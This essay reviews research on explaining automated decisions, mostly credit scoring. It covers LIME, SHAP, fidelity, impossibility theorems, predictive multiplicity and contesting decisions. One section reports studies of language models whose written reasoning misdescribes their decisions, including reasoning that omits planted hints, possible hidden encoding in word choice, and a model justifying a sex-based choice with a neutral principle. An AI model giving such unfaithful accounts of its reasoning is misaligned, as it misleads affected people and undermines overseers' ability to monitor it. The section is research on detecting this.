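People did hardly better than guessing with the two least accurate kinds of highlighting. Perfect highlighting helped only some people. Of the 51 who got it, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of cases correctly, while many of the others stayed near 50 percent. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with the worst highlighting, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the group with the best.

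Confidence can also rise without much gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to a related question, first alone and then with the model's own explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A two-point gain in accuracy in such a small study could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" prediction.

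### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of the person. The model is given the explanation and predicts what the system being explained will do. Researchers can then test thousands of explanations, but a language model may respond to them very differently from a person.

Hong and Roth's study suggests that explanations help models predict a system's answers more than they help people. Explanations raised the accuracy of two judge models by about 15 and 30 points on average, compared with two points for people. The comparison is rough, because the judge models saw explanations from more models and could conclude that no answer followed from what they had read. But even on the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions matched only about 60 percent of the time, compared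 with the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses.

An explanation can also improve predictions by giving information about the task. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model to predict how three smaller ones would answer questions about a text. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while reading justifications written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. The researchers then used one model's reasoning to predict the others' answers. The reasoning of Meta's Llama improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from clues about the text, which would help to predict any competent reader's answers.

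In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models standing in for people can predict a text classifier's outputs without using the explanation. They tested this on several classifiers, including one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. But with only the task description and the category names, stand-ins scored above 70 percent on several datasets, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations usually changed their scores little.

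In one comparison, an explanation method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor", and treated these words as evidence against the category. The stand-in had the same average score with both methods.

One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the stand-in has to learn from the explanations what each label means. However, an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues wrote a fake explanation that outscored every real method, although it gave only the profession each label stood for and no information about how the classifier worked.

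Their stand-ins were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task itself, which would make them more likely to take the shortcut. Researchers still rely on stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the score of a trained stand-in to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing an earlier correlation with human judgements. These scores are weak evidence of what an applicant or a loan officer would understand until someone shows that such a correlation holds for the explanations and tasks in question.

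### What a correct prediction proves

People can predict a system correctly for the wrong reasons. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who did well with perfect highlighting, only 12 could name the AI's rule, while nine named a different pattern and two named none. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since the curves were abstract and the answers short. Conversely, of the 17 people who named the rule when the highlighting was 85 percent accurate, nine predicted fewer than 80 percent of the cases correctly.

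Someone who predicts every decision correctly may still not know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that to find out, people need an explanation of how the model was developed, not just of the model itself. Success in prediction tests therefore cannot show that a decision is justified.

Baer and colleagues defend prediction as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that cannot help people predict a simple system in a controlled experiment is unlikely to help them make better decisions in practice. This is convincing in the case of someone planning a new application, who has to predict what the lender will do. It is less convincing in the case of an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. That person needs to learn that the entry exists, and can dispute it without being able to predict any other decision.

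### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments compared a readable model with an opaque one and its explanations on the same decisions about people. A better experiment would train the scorecard and the 500 trees on the same loans and randomly assign applicants or loan officers to five groups. For each model, one group would see only past decisions, and another would also see the scorecard itself or the explanations of the trees' decisions. The fifth group would see the trees' decisions with explanations from a different model, to measure how much of any gain comes from general information about lending.

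All participants would then predict new decisions and the effects of changes, including cases close to the threshold and cases where the model was wrong. They would also state the rule in their own words and repeat the test from memory a few weeks later. Baer and colleagues calculated that about 50 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Detecting half that difference, 4.3 points, would take about four times as many people, or roughly 200 per group.

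If people predicted the scorecard's decisions much better than those of the explained trees, lenders would have a strong reason to prefer readable models wherever applicants need to plan. If people predicted both equally well, predictability would give the competitor no reason to replace its trees. If neither the scorecard nor the explanations helped more than a list of past decisions, lenders would find it hard to justify either one on the grounds that it helps people understand what the lender will do.

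## Whether an explanation describes what the model really did

People can understand an explanation even when it is false. If the competitor's letter gives the missed payment as the reason, but the 500 trees' decision depended on income, the applicant will understand the letter and work on the wrong problem. How closely an explanation matches the model is called its fidelity. Supporters of readable models think any explanation from a separate method risks being unfaithful in this way, while supporters of post hoc explanation think deployers can measure that risk and keep it small.

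### Near one applicant and further away

*Local fidelity* is how well an explanation matches the model on cases close to the one explained, and *global fidelity* is how well it matches on all the cases the model handles. LIME is designed only for local fidelity. For the applicant with 35 points, it produced a formula that adds 2 points for every year at the address, with no limit, whereas the scorecard adds at most 20 points for those years. The table changes only the years at the address and keeps the applicant's income and missed payment the same.

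| Years at the address | Scorecard | LIME's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 35, refused | 35, refused |
| 5 | 39, refused | 39, refused |
| 10 | 49, refused | 49, refused |
| 11 | 49, refused | 51, approved |
| 15 | 49, refused | 59, approved |

An applicant who trusted the formula would wait eight years for a loan that the lender would still refuse.

A high average can hide this kind of failure. If the formula and the scorecard disagree on 40 of 1,000 applicants, all with more than ten years at their address, the formula's global fidelity is still 96 percent. A surrogate can also match the model's decisions for the wrong reasons. If nearly everyone with a missed payment also rents their home, a rule about renting could match most of the scorecard's refusals, even though the scorecard has no input for renting.

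### When two methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can seem to contradict each other even about the scorecard, which both describe exactly.

| Input | Weight in LIME's formula | Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | −15 | −12 |
| Time at current address, per year | +2 | −4 |
| Monthly income, per 100 euros | +1 | −6 |

LIME gives time at address a positive weight because another year would add points. The feature's Shapley share is negative because the applicant has been at their address for less time than the average applicant.

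*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduces six measures of such differences. On three of them, the two explanations above score 3/3 for shared inputs, 1/3 for matching ranks and 1/3 for matching signs. If an analyst measured income in thousands of euros, its weight would rise to 10 and the two rankings would match, although the lender's decisions would stay the same.

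The measures came from interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data with seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data with 20 inputs, and they disagreed severely on news articles. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, but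 two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Few people had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two tried to measure fidelity. Relying on intuition is especially risky, because a doctor who used it to choose between two explanations of the pneumonia model would have rejected the accurate one, which showed that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk.

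When two explanations disagree, neither is necessarily false, because the methods may measure different things. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimated a 30-year-old's probability of diabetes at 23.5 percent. According to SHAP, the person's age raised the estimate, but according to the paper's new method, it lowered it. SHAP measures how the output changes when the age moves away from the average. The new method measures how much learning the age should change someone's guess about the output. Age also gives information about the other inputs, so both results can be right. But a patient who reads only "your age lowered the estimate" can't tell which of the two was measured.

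### What the impossibility theorem proves

People cannot use some attributions to answer the question they usually have, however carefully an analyst computes them. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and each gives its applicants 30 points on average.

| Monthly income | Lender A | Lender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,300 euros | 23 | 25 |
| 2,400 euros | 24 | 24 |
| 2,500 euros | 25 | 23 |
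| **Average over all applicants** | **30** | **30** |

An applicant with 2,400 euros gets a Shapley share of −6 from each lender, since 24 − 30 = −6. A small raise would help at lender A and hurt at lender B, but the applicant can't tell that from the −6.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each share depends only on that input's own function.

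The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the person's value and that the comparison group includes people outside that range. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the person and almost any other way further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Under these assumptions, one can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the person and any chosen attribution.

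Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two claims, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". Let specificity be the chance that they accept the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that they accept the second when that one is true. Both refer to the model on which the person does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. Anyone who wants to be right 90 percent of the time when the second claim is true can count on being right only 10 percent of the time when the first is true.

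The theorem doesn't apply to someone who knows the model is a plain weighted sum, because the attribution then reveals the direction. Its exact wording also excludes the 500 trees, whose output changes in steps rather than slopes, though the example of the two lenders works as well with steps. More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that attributions reveal the direction, but they might still do so for the models people train.

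Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tables of data, including credit applications, and three sets of images. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they focus on the model's behavior near the case being explained. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The networks were small, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

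### When the deployer chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation available, but a lender that expects a lawsuit may not. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that every explanation method depends on human choices, many of them defensible. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A deployer with an interest in the outcome can therefore choose the plausible explanation that suits it best, and outsiders will find it very hard to show that it should have chosen another.

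Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the deployer's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing how the model treats different groups. This supports the case for records and tests and, to some extent, the case for readable models. They expect readable models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research on how such models hold up in adversarial situations.

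The argument is stronger against attributions than against counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can detect a false counterfactual by running the model once on the changed input.

Without that access, the ambiguity can also put the examiner at a disadvantage. Rawal and colleagues note that outside auditors often build a second model that mimics a company's system and then explain the mimic. The company can object that a different mimic would have led to a different explanation.

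### Narrower claims and guarantees

Defenders of post hoc methods can accept most of this and make a narrower claim. An attribution that comes with its comparison group has a definite meaning, such as "compared with the average applicant, your missed payment lowered your score by 12 points". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists each method's guarantees and their conditions. The general-purpose version of SHAP matches the exact Shapley values only with an unlimited number of samples. A version for trees calculates them exactly, so the competitor could have exact values for its 500 trees, although those values may not answer the applicant's question.

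*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that SHAP satisfies several stability requirements only under certain conditions. One is that the model is smooth, which tree models are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 5 percent change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of the models where this is possible, without false alarms. This guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, which again excludes tree-based models. Even so, it is generally better to test the claim that matters than to infer it from an attribution.

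Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains it on the same data with different random numbers, the two inputs can swap places in the ranking about half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed this kind of instability.

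Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which cuts the share of reversals to below 1 percent and reports inputs as tied when the data can't separate them. This is a clear improvement for a scientist studying what predicts default, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because the average describes all the models and only one of them made the decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) avoids ranking correlated inputs by giving a single share to the whole group. A lender could report one share for "income and debts", though the applicant might still want to know which of the two to improve.

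*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes another approach, which is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Analysts would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can make a decision and also write the explanation for it. If the competitor replaced its trees with a language model, it could ask why the model refused the applicant and get a fluent answer. But that answer is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that led to the refusal.

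Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this text can mislead:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons that fit it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
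- The model may need the extra steps to compute its answer, but use them for something other than what the words describe. The test is to alter or remove steps and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the answers worse, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the first kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not, and in 11.8 percent neither did. Users who saw only the answer would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases. An applicant usually gets only the final letter, so an auditor with access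 to the reasoning could learn much more, though in these cases the auditor would still have missed the hint about one time in eight.

Hints planted by researchers are an artificial test, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that even tests with a known right answer are tied to particular tasks. *Position* (2026) cites Barez and colleagues' 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* for the warning that chain-of-thought reasoning can mislead. It describes a more general test, in which a researcher changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The paper also proposes training models to pass this test.

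Results for the newest models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent reports consistently find some unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. The report also found that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment easier but doesn't show that any takes place. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not systematically cover faithfulness. None of the three companies publishes a set of tests covering all three problems.

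The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answer questions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

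(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the score is 5 / 20, or 25 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent.

Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer, to check that a model's own explanations did more than give clues about the task. The other models' explanations helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

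Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. But such concealed bias was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The misleading explanations seem to have come more from difficulty describing how the models used complicated information than from a habit of hiding prejudice.

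### True reasons that don't help

When fixed rules make a decision and a language model only writes the letter explaining it, researchers can check the letter exactly. Arunkumar V (2026) did this for seven rule systems in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. Four control access to software and documents, and three cover eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home it could live in. Either fact alone made the family ineligible. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

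The study counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it mentions would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. When several reasons each block the request, a useful explanation has to mention facts that could be changed to remove all of them. In six of the seven systems, fixing a single reason could reverse almost none of the refusals that had several.

Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 invented refusals. The table gives the range of results for refusals that mostly had two or more independent reasons, when the prompt asked for a short explanation.

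| Models | Useful explanations |
| --- | --- |
| 11 small open models | 23–70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% |
| 5 models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% |

Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of four of the open models from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. Refusals with four or more reasons remained difficult. The five Anthropic and OpenAI models averaged 84 percent on them, and the weakest scored 76 percent.

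Three language models judged whether the reasons stated in a sample of explanations were true. They rated 84 to 89 percent of the sample as correct or nearly so, but these ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones only slightly better than chance. When the models were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one separated them almost perfectly. In the terms of Markus and colleagues, the failed explanations were sound but incomplete, so checking only for soundness will not catch them.

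The measure is generous because it counts an explanation as useful even if the applicant would have to work out the right change alone. Arunkumar V also had three open models say what applicants should change, then made exactly those changes. Only 17 to 21 percent of the explanations led to approval. The cases were invented and the rules simplified, so none of these figures measures how often real applicants get bad advice. A language model also extracted the reasons from each explanation, though its verdicts matched a human's on 95 percent of a sample of 200.

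All the open models that had much room to improve did better when asked to name every rule that blocked the request. Giving models the complete list of reasons, calculated from the rules, worked even better. Three open models given this list wrote useful explanations 95 percent of the time on average. A lender that uses a language model to write its letters could calculate the complete list of reasons from its scorecard and give it to the model, then run each suggested change through the scorecard before sending the letter.

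## Whether an explanation helps a person overturn a wrong decision

An explanation can be clear and true without helping a person challenge a decision, although researchers and deployers often defend explanations on the grounds that they do help. The applicant with 35 points, for example, may correctly learn that the missed payment caused the refusal and still have no argument that the refusal was a mistake.

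### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

An applicant who uses *recourse* accepts the decision, changes something and applies again, for example after finding a job that pays 3,900 euros a month. *Contestability* lets the applicant argue that the lender should have approved the original application, perhaps because the missed payment belongs to someone else. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the difference. In this account, recourse changes the facts as well as the decision, since a better-paid applicant gets the loan and repays it, whereas a successful challenge changes only the decision, because the facts already favoured the applicant.

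Advice about recourse can therefore mislead someone whom the lender has judged wrongly. If the missed payment was actually someone else's, "earn 1,500 euros more a month" correctly describes how to get a passing score, but it leaves the applicant to make up for the lender's error.

Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual about race, sex or age is useless for recourse, because people can't readily change these things, but it may be what someone needs to show discrimination. One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

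Recourse can also fail because the rules may change before the person applies again. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025) note in *Systemizing Multiplicity* that a model update can invalidate earlier advice and waste the person's efforts. If the lender raises its threshold to 55 next year, the applicant who now earns 3,900 euros will still have 50 points and be refused again. Wachter and colleagues mention one possible solution: "freezing" the model for each person, so that the lender judges the second application by the same rules as the first.

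### Wrong by the lender's own standards

To say when a decision is wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues compare what the lender did with what it was trying to do. They define three decisions:

normatively correct: approve if y = 1

epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ

actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. The person's true details are x, and p(x) is the true chance that someone with those details repays. The lender sets the threshold τ, the lowest chance of repayment it will accept. It doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the details in its file, x̃.

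Suppose the lender requires a more than 85 percent chance of repayment, and 60 of every 100 people with this applicant's details repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct because it follows from the risk the lender has chosen to accept, but it is normatively incorrect for the 60 who would have repaid. If 90 of the 100 would repay, refusing them all is epistemically incorrect but normatively correct for the 10 who would have defaulted.

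"Correct" here only means consistent with the lender's own aims. An applicant might still object that 85 percent is too strict, or that the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside because other researchers discuss them widely. They think that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and that a lender can hardly dismiss an argument based on its own principles.

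They then distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether this person would repay | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from this person's true details | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
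| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

### An error nearby

Lawyers and philosophers have often assumed that people can contest a decision by combining an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on the German credit data. They trained a large decision tree and found the refused applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more should not turn a refusal into an approval, so the model must be wrong somewhere.

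The tree was easy to criticize because it was right in about 68 percent of the test cases, while a lender that approved everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. But the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Freiesleben and colleagues prove it with an invented lender that approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 percent. The lender's model doubles the true chance for applicants whose true chance is 50 percent or less. For the rest, its estimate wrongly falls as the true chance rises.

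| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Refuse | **Approve** |
| 49% | 98% | Refuse | **Approve** |
| 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

Each explanation method reveals a real fault in this model without showing that the decision in question is wrong:

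- A *counterfactual* tells the person at 20 percent that someone very similar, at 26 percent, would get the loan. Similar people should get the same decision, and these two should. But the mistake is the other person's approval.
- *LIME* tells the person at 60 percent that being a better risk would lower the estimate. That is absurd, yet the model decides correctly about this person and about everyone within ten points.
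- *Anchors* gives the person at 55 percent a rule that the model approves everyone between 25 and 75 percent. Anyone who knows that people below 50 percent should be refused can see that the rule is too generous. The person at 55 percent still deserves the loan.

These examples rely on intuitions that are often wrong. A lender may treat two nearly identical applicants differently because one is 17 and the other is 18, and only the adult can sign a contract. An applicant with a very high income may also have irregular earnings that make repayment less likely.

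### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models make different predictions about the same person. Suppose the applicant missed the payment 18 months ago, and an equally accurate scorecard deducts points only for payments missed in the last 12 months. Under that scorecard, the applicant scores 20 + 24 + 6 = 50 points and gets the loan. If the lender had no particular reason to prefer its own scorecard, the refusal was partly a matter of luck.

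A lender can measure this by training many models in the same way, varying only choices that could reasonably have gone differently. For each applicant,

chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

If 30 of 100 models approve the applicant and 70 refuse, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about them, because either the 30 or the 70 are wrong. The lender has to draw the 100 models at random, without regard to the applicant's data, because anyone who searches long enough may find an accurate model that approves a particular person.

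This is weaker evidence for a reversal than it seems. The formula gives the risk of error before the lender picks a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. It also uses the smaller share of the models, which can never exceed half. If 90 of the 100 models would approve the applicant and the lender uses one of the other ten, the applicant has a strong complaint, but the formula gives only 10 percent. An applicant who cites the vote has to assume that the majority is more likely to be right. Even if all 100 models refuse, they may be making the same mistake.

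Equally good models seem to disagree more often in some cases than in others. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that has estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending for over 15 years. Similarly accurate models agreed about individuals much more than in the theoretical worst case. For medical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that conflicting predictions can harm patients, but reports fewer conflicts when a larger model improves accuracy.

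Singh and Castillo found that giving each prisoner the lowest risk estimate from any of the models dealt effectively with the arbitrariness. A lender could similarly approve everyone whom at least one good model approves, but it would accept more risk than it had chosen. Using disagreement between models to flag doubtful cases would be less risky. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes giving deployers this information so that they can judge whether an output is reliable enough for the person concerned. Freiesleben and colleagues want the affected person to have it too.

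### Wrong data and overlooked facts

The case is much simpler when the data are wrong. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, the correct score is 50 and its own rule requires it to approve the loan. To uphold the refusal, it would have to doubt its own scorecard. But the error has to be large enough to change the decision. If the applicant has lived at the address for five years, rather than the three recorded, the correct score is 39 and the refusal stands.

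Applicants therefore need to see the data the lender used and find out what a correction would change. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if* access, which would let applicants run a limited number of altered applications through the model.

Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. Suppose the applicant has a signed offer for a job that pays 3,900 euros. The recorded income of 2,400 euros is still correct, and the scorecard has no line for job offers. If the lender counts the new salary, and the applicant doesn't have to move, the score rises to 50. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information *overruling evidence*. They base the idea on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should judge by all the evidence they have.

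With this kind of evidence, the applicant has to explain to the lender why the offer makes repayment more likely, which reverses their usual roles. Such evidence is also the closest most people can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect, because nobody can prove today that a borrower will repay. A student accused of cheating, by contrast, can produce drafts that show who wrote the essay.

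Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that adding evidence to ideal predictions never increases the number of wrong decisions on average. The proof works if the threshold for approval is a 50 percent chance of repayment, but not if it is higher. Suppose a lender requires a chance of more than 90 percent and has 200 applicants who each seem to have a 94 percent chance. It approves them all, and 12 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them are certain to repay and the other 100 have an 88 percent chance. The lender now refuses the second hundred, 88 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 88 mistakes instead of 12. It may still be better off, since a default costs it far more than a lost customer. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims but can lead to more unjustified refusals. Applicants who choose what to submit avoid this danger, though the lender then has reason to wonder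 what they left out.

### A reason to look again or a reason to reverse

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations help people find errors in their data. A deployer may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and someone who doesn't know which ones mattered has to check them all. An applicant who is told "Without the missed payment, you would have received the loan" knows which entry to check.

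This works only if the counterfactual happens to mention the wrong entry. If the letter instead says that an income of 3,900 euros would have been enough, the applicant learns nothing about the stranger's missed payment. Huang and Grote make the same objection using the example of an invented mortgage applicant whose debts the bank has recorded incorrectly. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, they conclude that the bank should simply show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

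Huang and Grote find counterfactuals more useful in two other situations. One is discrimination, where "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to support a complaint. Even then, a person may have to check many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

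In the other situation, the model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for this person. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on the diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron. But this person has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply. They call the thalassemia "overruling evidence". The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but it shows the patient which fact to bring up.

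Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different standards of success. Huang and Grote ask only for enough information to trigger a review, which they distinguish from enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal. Both positions can be right about the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks. The tree gave different answers to two nearly identical requests, so if both deserve the same answer, exactly one decision is wrong. That is a very good reason for someone to look at the file, though it doesn't entitle the applicant to the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call such errors a "very weak signal" because most models err somewhere. That seems too dismissive when the error must be in one of two nearly identical cases.

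The two papers also use different names for similar remedies. Freiesleben and colleagues present what-if access as going beyond explanation methods. Huang and Grote recommend limited queries, which are nearly the same thing, but call them counterfactual explanations. In both, the affected person chooses the question. Huang and Grote would add case workers who know which questions are worth asking, as a doctor knows what to ask a patient with an unexplained headache.

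They differ more seriously about the deployer's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender wants to approve people who will repay and will therefore welcome evidence of a mistake, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote assume that the lender may prefer to hide its errors. Huang and Grote's assumption seems safer for designing a procedure, particularly since the lender would also train the 100 models and report how they voted.

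### How often people challenge decisions and win

American health insurers publish some of the best figures on challenges to decisions. The figures cover all decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance, whether or not software was involved. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), private insurers in Medicare, a programme mainly for older people, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those. Appeals changed only about 9 percent of all denials.

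These figures don't mean that four out of five denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF adds that some of the original requests may have lacked required documents. In those cases the appeal succeeded because of a fact missing from the original request, not a fault found in the insurer's reasoning.

The chance of winning an appeal also depends on who checks the result. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed non-urgent denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews every denial that the insurer upholds on appeal, which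 may make insurers more careful.

Disputes over credit reports show how people fare when the data are wrong. In a 2012 study by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, one in four participants found errors in their reports that might affect their scores. Four out of five who filed a dispute got some change. Often the change didn't affect the score, but about a fifth of those who had found errors, or roughly one in 20 of all participants, moved to a better risk category.

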